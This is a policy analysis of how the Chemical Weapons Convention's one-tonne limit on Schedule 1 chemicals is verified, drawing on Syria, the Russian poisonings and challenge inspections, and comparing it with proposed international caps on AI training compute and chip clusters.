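The superpowers had far more trouble agreeing on who would check compliance. At their July 1977 talks, summarised in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the American ambassador, Adrian Fisher, asked for on-site checks on the destruction of stocks, investigations of suspected violations and monitoring of super-toxic chemicals made for peaceful purposes. His Soviet counterpart, Viktor Likhatchev, preferred "national control", under which each state would police itself but could exchange information with others and take complaints to the UN Security Council. He argued that a state's decision to join the treaty was enough to guarantee its compliance. The American telegram that reported Soviet agreement to a ceiling also reported little progress towards on-site verification, which the delegation regarded as the central unresolved issue.

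The papers of the early 1980s show the same division. Under the USSR's proposal, a state suspected of cheating could refuse an inspection if it gave "sufficiently convincing explanations". The United States wanted a "stringent obligation" to admit inspectors, with any refusal reported to the Security Council. The two sides were closer on the facility that would make the permitted tonne, because the USSR was already willing to consider international inspections there.

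In early 1984 the Soviet Union also accepted continuous international inspection of the destruction of stocks, which West Germany's delegation called "most encouraging". The American draft treaty followed in April. A Soviet commentary on the Marxists Internet Archive accused Washington of taking "extra precautions to rule out any possibility of further progress". At the end of 1989 the conference's draft already included the one-tonne limit, but the conference still had not agreed on rules for challenge inspections.

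The two governments had little reason to disagree about the limit itself. They had proposed the same figure within seven months of each other, and both were negotiating to give up arsenals thousands of times larger. Neither had a civilian industry that needed these chemicals by the tonne. The main civilian objection was that medicine and research needed some of them, and negotiators could meet it by allowing a few kilograms.

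## The declared sites and how they are inspected

Most members of the Convention declare no production of Schedule 1 chemicals. At the end of 2024, 24 states had 28 declared sites between them, according to the OPCW (2025). All 28 were open to routine inspection, and inspectors visited 11 of them that year.

| Type of site | Declared | Open to routine inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share inspected | Inspector-days per visit |
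|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 20.8 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18.0 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 9.8 |
| Other chemical plants | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8.3 |

The last row covers plants that make organic chemicals not on any of the three lists but that might be able to make materials for weapons. An inspector-day is one inspector's work for one day, so the average visit to a Schedule 1 site was equivalent to four inspectors working for about five days.

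Schedule 1 sites made up 0.6 per cent of the sites open to routine inspection but took 10 per cent of the inspector-days. The OPCW made 11 visits to these sites. If it had visited them as rarely as it visits ordinary chemical plants, it would have made about one that year. The 11 visits took only 229 inspector-days, roughly what one full-time employee works in a year. The OPCW can give these sites this much attention because there are so few of them.

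The OPCW carried out a total of 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021, and 200 in 2024. By the end of August 2025 it had done 4,891 since the treaty took effect, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), an OPCW background paper for a United Nations conference. Members have agreed a budget that returns the number to 241 in 2027, which the UK government welcomed in its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*. Reaching that number depends on members paying their contributions, and the shortfall of late 2026 makes this doubtful.

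Inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" in the 200 industry inspections of 2024. But 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 inspections, inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declarations. Errors in declarations also led inspectors to make three visits to ordinary chemical plants that did not qualify for inspection. These results combine all four types of site, so they do not show how many of the problems arose at Schedule 1 sites.

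### From opening a site to reporting on it

Inspectors start from what the state has told them. Part VI, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, sets a deadline for each document. If a state opened a single small-scale facility on 1 July 2026, its first deadlines would be:

- 2 January 2026, 180 days before opening: the state sends the OPCW the exact location, a list of equipment and detailed diagrams.
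- Before 1 July 2026: the state and the OPCW conclude a facility agreement, which sets out the inspection procedures for that site.
- 2 October 2026, about 90 days before the new year: the state forecasts which Schedule 1 chemicals the site will make in 2027, how much of each, and for what purpose.
- 31 March 2027, 90 days after the end of the year: the state reports what the site did in 2026.

In an initial inspection, the OPCW compares the building with its technical description and checks that the reaction vessels are within the limits. The state must give another 180 days' notice before altering the plant. The smaller declared sites follow much the same timetable, but their forecasts must also state when production will take place. The treaty does not require this from the main site, even though that site may make far more.

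In the forecast, a government commits to a figure before production begins. If inspectors find a site making 40 kg of an agent when the state forecast 5 kg, they can ask why, even though both amounts are far below a tonne. The yearly report is less useful as an early warning, because if a site makes too much in the first week of January, the state does not have to report it until the end of March the following year, almost 15 months later.

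An inspection could uncover the excess sooner, but the treaty sets no fixed interval between visits. The OPCW decides how often to inspect based on the risk posed by the chemicals, the site and the work done there. At the 2024 rate, inspectors would visit the average Schedule 1 site every two and a half years.

Part VI also requires "monitoring with on-site instruments", which could record activity while inspectors are away. The OPCW's account of industry verification in 2024 covers inspections, declarations and chemical sampling, but includes nothing about these instruments at Schedule 1 sites. If no such instruments are in use, inspectors have to reconstruct most of a site's activity from its records.

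Sampling is uncommon too. Inspectors took and analysed samples during six industry inspections in 2024, compared with 11 in 2015 and none in 2021 or 2022. A sample can reveal an undeclared chemical, but it gives little indication of how much the site made.

#### Meeting the deadlines

Most states file on time. The OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2024) reports that 21 of the 24 states met the deadline for their 2025 forecasts. The OPCW's note of the same title (2025) gives the same figures for the 2026 forecasts. Finland and Serbia are missing from both lists of states that filed on time.

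Finland's forecast for 2026 was 11 days late, Serbia's 26 and Belgium's 34, according to the dates in the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). These delays were short enough that the OPCW still had every state's forecast before the year began. For the reports on what Schedule 1 sites did in 2024, Belgium missed the deadline by one day and Singapore by four, but Serbia filed almost four months late.

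The OPCW issues its tally of forecasts each October. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists the note on the 2027 forecasts under 16 October 2026.

These records are good evidence that the 24 governments take the procedure seriously, but they are no evidence that the quantities on the forms are correct. Inspectors have to verify those quantities at the site.

### Checking the quantities with a material balance

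A material balance compares what a site should have left with what it has. Most of the entries come from the yearly report, which gives the amounts the site made, used, received and shipped within the country, and the amount in store at the end of the year. The opening stock is the previous year's closing stock. Exports and imports are in a separate yearly declaration on international transfers, so the balance requires both documents.

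Suppose a site starts the year with 200 kg of a nerve agent. It makes 150 kg, uses 120 kg in tests that destroy it, and ships 50 kg to a military laboratory. It should have 180 kg left:

200 kg + 150 kg − 120 kg − 50 kg = 180 kg

If inspectors weigh the stock on 31 December and find about 180 kg, the account balances. If they find 165 kg, 15 kg is missing. The site may have failed to record an experiment, some of the agent may have decomposed, or someone may have taken it.

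Small gaps are unavoidable because no scale or logbook is perfect. If each of the five figures can be wrong by about 1 per cent, and the errors are independent, the combined error is:

√(2² + 1.5² + 1.2² + 0.5² + 1.8²) ≈ 3.3 kg

A gap of 3 kg would therefore be unremarkable, but a gap of 15 kg would need an explanation. Although 15 kg is only 1.5 per cent of the one-tonne limit and would hardly affect whether the state had complied, it is a large amount of nerve agent to lose.

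The entry for use is the hardest to verify. Inspectors can weigh what remains in store and compare the 50 kg shipment with the recipient's paperwork, but they cannot weigh the 120 kg of agent that has been used. For that, they depend on laboratory notes, test results and waste records. Almost every entry in an account of training compute would be hard to verify for the same reason.

A balance can also close when the site is cheating. If staff secretly make an extra 20 kg and remove it before the inspectors arrive, the books omit both the production and the removal, and the arithmetic still gives 180 kg.

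To catch this, inspectors can work backwards from the ingredients. Suppose the declared process needs 1.2 kg of a listed precursor for every kilogram of agent. The declared 150 kg would then require 180 kg of precursor. If inspectors find from the stores that the site used 204 kg, it had enough to make 170 kg, which is 20 kg more than it declared. The treaty helps by requiring each site to report the listed precursors it used. It does not require reports on ingredients outside the three schedules, so the method works less well for processes that start from common chemicals.

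A site's equipment also limits how much it could have hidden. Inspectors know the size of the vessels, and operating logs or worn parts may show roughly how often staff used them. This evidence does not give an exact figure, but it makes a large false entry hard to sustain because staff would have to falsify several kinds of record consistently.

### Porton Down

The United Kingdom's single small-scale facility is at Porton Down, part of the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which oversees British compliance with the treaty, covers the site's most recent year in its *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

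In March 2025 Britain reported on its Schedule 1 activities of the year before, 13 days ahead of the deadline. In August it sent its forecast for 2026, earlier than any of the other 23 states. The OPCW carried out five routine inspections in the country during 2025. Two were at Porton Down, one of them at the single small-scale facility and the other at a facility that stores and destroys old chemical weapons. The department says all five ended without unresolved issues. The OPCW's published totals do not break results down by site, so the public has only the British account of how the inspections went.

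Britain has had one Schedule 1 inspection every two years since 2013, slightly more often than the worldwide average implied by the 2024 figures. Only one British organisation has filed Schedule 1 declarations since 2010, so these inspections were almost certainly all at Porton Down. Inspections used to be more frequent, with 15 in the first 11 years of the treaty, when two organisations filed declarations, and eight in the 18 years since.

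British law goes further than the treaty's reporting rules by requiring a licence to produce, possess or use Schedule 1 chemicals, with some exemptions for safety, for medical research and to avoid needless paperwork. In 2025 the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero licensed 11 organisations for pharmaceutical, medical or research work, only two of which could make the chemicals. In 2023 it licensed 12, three of them as producers, according to its *Annual Report for 2023 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2024).

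Only one organisation in Britain files Schedule 1 declarations, so the other licensed producers presumably make less than the 100 g at which the treaty's reporting rules apply. If so, the OPCW would not learn of them from Britain's declarations, but the department would know about them because every licence holder must report its yearly production and use.

The department gives the one-tonne limit as a reason for this licensing. In principle, its officials can add the licence holders' amounts to Porton Down's to get a national total that includes laboratories that only store or use the chemicals. Part VI does not require states to collect this information, so a government without a similar licensing system may not know its exact total.

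### Transfers and withdrawals

A state can also acquire Schedule 1 chemicals from abroad. In their reports for 2023, 17 states declared 29 international transfers. Both the sender and the recipient must notify the OPCW of each shipment and include it in their yearly declarations, so OPCW staff can compare two independent records. Both governments had done so for 28 of the transfers, and only the receiving state had for the other. Records for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals are much harder to reconcile, partly because these chemicals are traded so much more.

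Britain was involved in two transfers in 2023 and one in 2025, which was typical of this small traffic. The number of shipments doesn't indicate their weight, so 29 vials of a few milligrams each would count the same as 29 drums.

The OPCW's list of filings for 2024 shows that Germany and Russia both reported Schedule 1 transfers, although neither is among the 24 states with a declared production site. If they imported the chemicals, someone in each country held or used them at a site that did not have to file a declaration.

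The last lawful source of Schedule 1 chemicals was the old weapons stockpiles, from which states withdrew 2.913 tonnes for permitted purposes between 1997 and July 2023. This is the only figure by weight for Schedule 1 acquisitions in the OPCW's account of its verification work. The declared stocks of the most dangerous weapons came to about 70,494 tonnes, so states withdrew only about 41 grams per tonne. Withdrawals averaged about 110 kg a year for all the states with stockpiles combined.

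If any of these governments had needed close to a tonne a year for defensive testing, its stockpile would have been the easiest source, and the total would probably have been much higher. The figure therefore suggests that ordinary protective work uses far less than the treaty allows, though an average can hide a large withdrawal in a single year. It is weaker evidence about states that never had a declared stockpile and must make or import everything they need.

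### How close states come to one tonne

The OPCW receives production and storage figures for every declared site and can add them up for each state. Its public account of industry verification in 2024 gives the number of sites, visits and transfers, but no national production totals. Britain's yearly reports contain no quantities of Schedule 1 chemicals either. An outsider cannot tell from these documents whether a state makes 5 kg or 950 kg a year.

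The public figures give only a loose upper bound on combined production of 24 tonnes a year, which assumes that each of the 24 states makes the full tonne. The true amount is probably a small fraction of that, but this is a guess based mainly on the withdrawals. The OPCW's count of 28 sites does not separate the single small-scale facilities from the sites limited to 10 kg, so readers cannot tell which of the 24 states have a site that could lawfully make a large amount.

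Governments have reasons to keep these numbers private. The amount of nerve agent a country uses each year could indicate how much defensive testing it does, and a list of agents and quantities would indicate which attacks it expects. The OPCW accepts a good deal of secrecy. At one government's request, it refers to that country, one of the eight that declared chemical weapons stockpiles, only as "a State Party".

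If states published only their total holdings, rounded to the nearest 100 kg, outsiders could see that most were far below the limit without learning what any laboratory was testing. For now, the public has to trust the OPCW and the governments that report to it. The limit can still work, because inspectors have access to the detailed figures. But its record is hard to cite as proof that a numerical ceiling restrains states, because outsiders can't tell whether any state has ever come close enough to the ceiling to be restrained by it.

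Inspectors can check declared quantities at a few dozen known sites, but these checks would not uncover production in a building the state had never declared, as happened in Syria.

The main tool for undeclared sites is the challenge inspection. The state concerned cannot refuse one, although the OPCW's Executive Council can block the request with a three-quarters majority. OPCW staff practise for these inspections in regular exercises, but as of October 2025, more than 28 years after the treaty took effect, no member had requested one.

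## Syria and Russia: chemical agents made outside declared sites

Syria joined the Convention in autumn 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus, killed more than a thousand people. President Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility but agreed, under American and Russian pressure, to declare and give up its arsenal. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* puts the declared chemicals at about 1,300 tonnes. An international operation took them out of the country in 2014 for destruction, and inspectors later confirmed that Syria had destroyed all 27 production facilities it had declared.

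Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete. In 2014 the OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team began reviewing it with Syrian officials. By the end of 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and resolved seven, according to the OPCW. The other 19 concerned large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared or that inspectors had been unable to verify. The team keeps an issue open until it has enough information to settle it, so an open issue is not proof of a violation.

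Syria amended its declaration 20 times during those years, adding a production facility, four research and development facilities, work on six chemical warfare agents and a substantial number of munitions.

### How the gaps came to light

The team found many of the problems by looking for gaps and contradictions in Syria's submissions, and found others by analysing samples. In November 2018 inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at Barzah, a site of Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre. Six years later, Syrian officials still had not given them enough technical information to close the matter. Inspectors also asked about a chemical with both civilian and military uses that they had seen in September 2022, and again learned nothing new.

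These visits were less frequent than planned. In November 2016 the OPCW's Executive Council ordered inspections twice a year at Barzah and at the centre's other main site, Jamrayah. That schedule would have produced about 16 rounds by November 2024, but inspectors had reached only the eleventh.

Attacks during the war were stronger evidence of undeclared chemical weapons. The declared chemicals had left Syria in 2014, but the OPCW found that the Syrian air force had attacked with sarin and chlorine in March 2017. The sarin must have come from a stock that Syria had held back or from new production, and either would make the declaration incomplete. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in those attacks. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the other members suspended its voting rights.

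Lennie Phillips, a former OPCW inspector, took part in the 2013 mission to Syria and later led the OPCW's investigations of alleged attacks there. He told the UN Security Council in March 2026 that the investigations had made it clear that Assad's officials had not declared everything. According to the transcript in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), the officials had always maintained that they never lost control of their chemical weapons. If so, they could not blame the gaps in their declaration on material that rebels had captured.

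However, an attack isn't always evidence against the government. OPCW investigators concluded that Islamic State had fired sulfur mustard at the town of Marea in September 2015. In 2024 they found too little evidence to conclude that anyone had used chemical weapons in three alleged attacks in 2017.

Those findings count against Russia's complaint that the OPCW set out to incriminate Assad. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reports that Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, repeated the complaint in September 2026, saying the search for "so-called concealed elements" of the programme had dragged on for more than a decade. But four months earlier, inspectors helped by the new Syrian government had found undeclared munitions.

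### Access after December 2024

Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. Two months later Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, met the new leaders in Damascus. Global Issues' *Syria* (2025) describes the visit as a break with "11 years of obstruction". Inspectors began visiting sites in March 2025.

Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information that more than 100 others might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. In June 2025 a new Office of Special Missions took over the Declaration Assessment Team's work, and from October the OPCW kept a continuous presence in the country. By February 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations, taken 19 samples and collected over 6,000 documents, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). They had also interviewed former members of the programme.

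In August 2025 former Syrian experts told inspectors about a site near Aleppo with storage containers for precursors and 75 undeclared cylinders that might count as chemical weapons. The Syrian government was cooperating, but the visit had to wait five months for safe conditions. When inspectors arrived in late January 2026, they found more than a dozen of the containers emptied and the cylinders gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were, then said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, inspectors saw fragments that might have come from gas cylinders. The Syrian army opened an investigation.

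Conflict in the region then interrupted the work. Visits were on hold by 10 March 2026, and OPCW staff left Syria a week later. Deployments resumed that spring, and in early May a team went to several undeclared locations in the coastal north and the centre of the country. It found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The OPCW's May 2026 report of the same title says that Syria might have been required to declare at least four of the locations visited since March 2025, up from two in February. By then, samples from barrels buried at one location had shown two chemical warfare agents. The number of unresolved issues was still 19.

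In June the new government amended the declaration, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions. It also reported a nerve agent precursor, according to Europa Press' *La ONU anuncia que Siria ha empezado a destruir armas químicas* (2026). Syria regained its rights in the OPCW on 9 July. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under OPCW verification since 2014.

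The American envoy at the UN described the munitions awaiting destruction as Category 3 weapons, the treaty's class for unfilled munitions and equipment. *Syria announces 1st chemical materials destruction since fall of Assad regime* (News, 2026) reports that they included empty bombs and rockets of types linked to past attacks. Destroying them removes a means of delivering chemical agents but does not account for any missing agent.

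The search was still under way in late 2026. The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, visited Damascus in October and said the most urgent task was to assess the sites that posed the greatest proliferation risk, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. Syria's foreign minister said the obstacles were landmines, damaged sites and records that Assad's government had hidden or destroyed. Syria's UN envoy said Israeli strikes had also forced the cancellation of some visits, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reported that an OPCW team identified what was probably equipment for producing or using chemical weapons in early November.

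### Salisbury and Navalny

Russia declared the largest chemical arsenal of any member, nearly 40,000 tonnes, and the OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed all of it. On 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the English city of Salisbury. British government scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents first developed in the Soviet Union.

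Britain asked the OPCW for help. An OPCW team took its own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed the British identification. The OPCW reported that the chemical was very pure, but did not say who had made it or where. The Skripals survived, but that summer a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after coming into contact with the same chemical in a discarded perfume bottle.

The British government went further than the OPCW and blamed the Russian state for the attack. In April 2018 it told NATO that Russia had produced and stockpiled small quantities of Novichoks within the previous decade. Russia denied any part in the poisoning, denied having such a programme, and suggested that other countries could have made the agent. The laboratory results don't settle this dispute, because they identify the chemical but not who made it. The British case also rested on intelligence, which outsiders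 cannot fully check.

In August 2020 the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia to Moscow. He was flown to Berlin, where a German military laboratory found a nerve agent of the Novichok group. At Germany's request, the OPCW took its own blood and urine samples, and its laboratories also found a nerve agent. The chemical resembled the Novichoks that members had recently added to Schedule 1, but was not on the list. Again the OPCW did not say who was responsible. Western governments blamed Russia, which replied that its doctors had found no poison.

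In October 2021, 45 members questioned Russia about the poisoning under a treaty procedure that gave it ten days to answer. Russia rejected the accusation, and the exchange did not resolve the dispute.

### Correct declarations and complete declarations

Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. They can test whether it is correct by visiting the places it lists and comparing what they find with what it says. Testing whether it is complete means looking for places it doesn't list, and inspectors may not know where to start.

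Europa Press reports that inspectors who checked Syria's amended declaration after June 2026 confirmed that the declared inventories were accurate. They could do this within weeks because they knew what to count. The OPCW (2026) had meanwhile begun the far larger task of compiling a complete inventory of the programme's sites, equipment and munitions.

The one-tonne limit only helps inspectors check whether declared quantities are lawful. Suppose a state declares 20 kg of sarin at its single small-scale facility and secretly makes three tonnes elsewhere. Inspectors can weigh the 20 kg and confirm that the declared total is 980 kg below the limit. The actual total is more than three times the limit, but inspectors cannot learn this from the comparison because it leaves out the secret stock.

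A lower limit would not solve the problem. The Russian cases involved amounts suited to killing individuals, and any national limit that allowed protective research would also allow those amounts. Even a limit of one kilogram would allow more than 28,000 lethal doses at 35 mg each, the figure used earlier for the weakest super-toxic chemical.

The evidence that declarations were incomplete came from attacks, victims' blood, former weapons scientists and captured records. In Syria, much of this evidence became available only after the government fell.

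### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

Challenge inspections could reveal what a declaration leaves out. Members have not used them, and the reasons are largely inferred from the procedure and from these cases.

One difficulty in requesting an inspection is choosing a site. The Salisbury samples identified the poison but not the building it came from. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States did not ask for an inspection even when it had addresses. In August 2020, it placed trade restrictions on several Russian research institutes that it linked to chemical weapons work.

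A state that requested a challenge inspection would risk helping the country it suspected, because that country could present an inspection that found nothing as proof of innocence. The treaty requires at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives, and the inspected state then has up to 108 hours to let the team into the site, so the wait can last five days. The inspected state may also restrict access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Five days is too short to remove a factory, but a programme that works in grams might leave little to find.

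The requesting state also has to explain why it is suspicious, which could expose its spies or its surveillance methods. It might face a retaliatory request to inspect its own defence laboratories. If the inspection found a violation, the strongest response would have to come from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. That veto makes a request against Russia less attractive, and it protected Syria during Assad's rule.

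Governments had less confrontational options than a challenge inspection. In Syria, the Executive Council's September 2013 decision already let inspectors visit undeclared sites that other members identified, so a challenge inspection would have added little except a more public accusation. After the poisonings, Britain and Germany asked for technical assistance visits, in which the OPCW collects and analyses evidence in the country that requests help. Ukraine did the same in 2024, and laboratories found a riot control agent in a grenade and in soil from a trench. These visits can identify a chemical, but they give the OPCW no right to search the suspected country for the place where it was made.

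Challenge inspections did not deter Assad's government, and if the British allegation is true, they did not deter Russia either. They might still deter some other states, but nobody can count violations that never happened. Each year without a request for an inspection probably makes the first one harder to make, because other governments would see it as an exceptional accusation rather than a normal use of the treaty.

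### Production below one tonne

Defenders of the limit can reply that it works together with the rule on approved sites. Any production outside those sites is a breach, whatever the quantity, apart from the exemption for small laboratories. Inspectors who prove that a state made 2 kg of sarin in an unapproved military workshop do not also have to prove that it exceeded the one-tonne limit.

Making any amount of a Schedule 1 chemical as a weapon is already illegal, so the rule on sites matters most when a state disputes the purpose. A government caught with 2 kg of sarin could say it needed the agent to test gas masks. If it had made the sarin outside its two approved sites for protective work, that excuse would fail, and inspectors would not need to prove what the government had intended.

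The reply applies better to a programme like Syria's than to the one Britain alleges in Russia. A few grams would fit within the laboratory exemption, and a government could claim they were for medical research. The rule also covers only listed chemicals. Novichoks were not on Schedule 1 at the time of the Salisbury attack, and the chemical found in Navalny's blood was not on it in 2020. The rule does not cover chlorine either. OPCW investigators concluded in January 2026 that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people they could name and affecting dozens more. The ban on using toxic chemicals as weapons applied in all these cases, but the limit and the list of approved sites did not.

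A compute treaty could borrow the rule on sites by banning any training run above a small threshold outside an approved data centre. Inspectors could then prove a violation without adding up the country's total for the year. They would still have to find the data centre and show that its chips had been training a model, not just running one.

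## Draft AI agreements that set hard limits on training

One draft AI treaty combines a rule on approved sites with a numerical limit on training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning all large training runs and moving nearly all AI chips into declared, monitored data centres. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades.

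The draft has 15 articles, each with a commentary on its reasons and precedents. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. The authors accept that the political will for it does not yet exist, and they call their numbers guesses that need further study.

### Three thresholds for training runs

The draft treats training runs differently according to their size.

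| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report, no approval |
| Above 10²² and up to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

The government concerned must first report a run in the monitored band to the Coalition Technical Body, which would do a similar job to the OPCW's Technical Secretariat. The report must include all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the data centre and approve the run in writing before it starts. The developer may use only training methods on an approved list. The Technical Body can ask for copies of the model during training, and it can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour.

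The Technical Body may also make exceptions for activities that its Director-General considers safe, such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exception can allow a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft thus allows small runs for almost any purpose and lets officials decide which purposes justify a large one, whereas none of the purposes the Convention allows can justify more than a tonne.

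Two of the draft's definitions would make the limits harder to evade. The first counts either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so each 8-bit operation counts in full. If the treaty instead converted everything to 16-bit operations, an 8-bit operation would count as only half, and developers could use 8-bit arithmetic to do twice as much training under the same limit.

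Under the other definition, a training run includes any process that adjusts a model's parameters, whether the developer calls it pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A large search for the best training settings also counts if it adjusts parameters. Epoch AI's training compute estimates leave out such searches, so a count under the draft could be higher than Epoch's estimate for the same model.

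### The reasons for each figure

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They limit compute instead because it is relatively easy to define and measure.

They chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models trained with that much compute to be safe with 2025 training methods, and it leaves some margin for better methods. They admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They describe the figure as slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

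The limit is stricter than that comparison suggests, and would keep permitted training far below the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as the draft would allow, and the informal estimates for Claude Mythos put it at about 1,300 times. By the authors' count, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

The one-tonne limit was easier to set than a compute cap because there was a wide gap between the amount defence laboratories needed and the amount an army could use. Training compute has no such gap, because ordinary commercial models are trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and no one knows how much compute makes a model dangerous.

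The limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training applies to models that exist before the agreement starts. Developers have released the parameters of many of these models, so a treaty could not stop people from running them. It could still stop people from changing them substantially, which is why the draft has a separate limit for existing models. The draft does not explain why this limit is 10²³ FLOP.

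#### Sixteen chips

The lowest threshold, 10²² FLOP, is paired with a limit on hardware. Any cluster of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a declared facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same building or work together over a network. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them to declared sites. After that, they would update their register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

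Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own that many. The authors also chose the number to fit the training thresholds. They assume that the chips work in 8-bit format and reach half of their maximum speed:

16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

At this rate, 16 chips take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to cross the reporting threshold by accident, and training a banned model from scratch on an undeclared cluster would be impractical. The limit on further training is easier to break, because the same 16 chips could reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. A small company could do this without owning enough chips to trigger an inspection.

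A lower limit on chips would help, but small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. A limit of 16 chips is therefore already below the size they think governments could reliably detect, although they suggest the limit might have to fall to eight.

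### Who could change the numbers

The Coalition Technical Body would propose changes to the thresholds. The Executive Council above it would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and either could veto a change. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both council members approved it.

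This procedure is fast because so few governments take part. It is meant to be fast because better algorithms would let developers train more capable models within the same limit. However, a disagreement between the two council members could undo a change. If the Director-General cut the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP and China objected, the old limit would return after a month, even if every other country in the agreement wanted to keep the lower one.

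### The "Pause Button" proposals

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on ways to enforce a halt to large training runs, which it calls a "Compute Pause Button". It does not choose a limit, but mentions 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster as examples of thresholds for closer scrutiny in regulatory proposals. A cluster of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would contain about 50,000 H100s working at full speed in 8-bit format, roughly 3,000 times as many as the other draft would leave unmonitored.

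Their paper describes several kinds of limit that governments could combine:

- **Caps built into chips.** A secure processor next to the chip counts its operations and stops it when it reaches its limit.
- **Licences.** Each chip receives a budget of FLOP and stops or slows down when it has used it up. The owner must then ask an authority for more.
- **Fixed sets.** Hardware or building rules restrict how many chips can work together, or how fast they can exchange data.
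- **Production quotas.** Countries or groups of countries agree how many powerful AI chips their manufacturers may make.

The chip-level caps need hardware that does not yet exist and that the authors expect to take several years to develop. Licences could come sooner through changes to the chips' built-in software, possibly within a year, but a skilled and well-funded owner might be able to tamper with them.

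Al Ramiah and colleagues take the US Drug Enforcement Administration as one model for the quotas. The agency sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs based on how much it expects legitimate users to need. That method would produce a very different number from the one-tonne limit, which has stayed the same regardless of defence laboratories' use of nerve agents. A quota based on demand would rise as the AI industry grew unless governments decided to hold it down.

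### What each proposal limits

The table sets out the limits in both works.

| Proposal | Limit | Applies to | Exempt | Who sets or changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: training | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for existing models | Each run | Activities that officials judge safe | Technical Body, with an American or Chinese veto |
| Scher and colleagues: undeclared chips | 16 H100s or equivalent | Each cluster | Chips in declared facilities | The same |
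| Scher and colleagues: chip production | Optional, no figure | Total yearly output | Non-AI chips | Executive Council |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues: chip caps and licences | No figure | Each chip or device | Not specified | An international or national authority |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues: fixed sets | No figure | Each cluster | Not specified | International or national regulators |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues: production quotas | No figure | Each producing country or bloc | Less powerful chips | Governments, by agreement |

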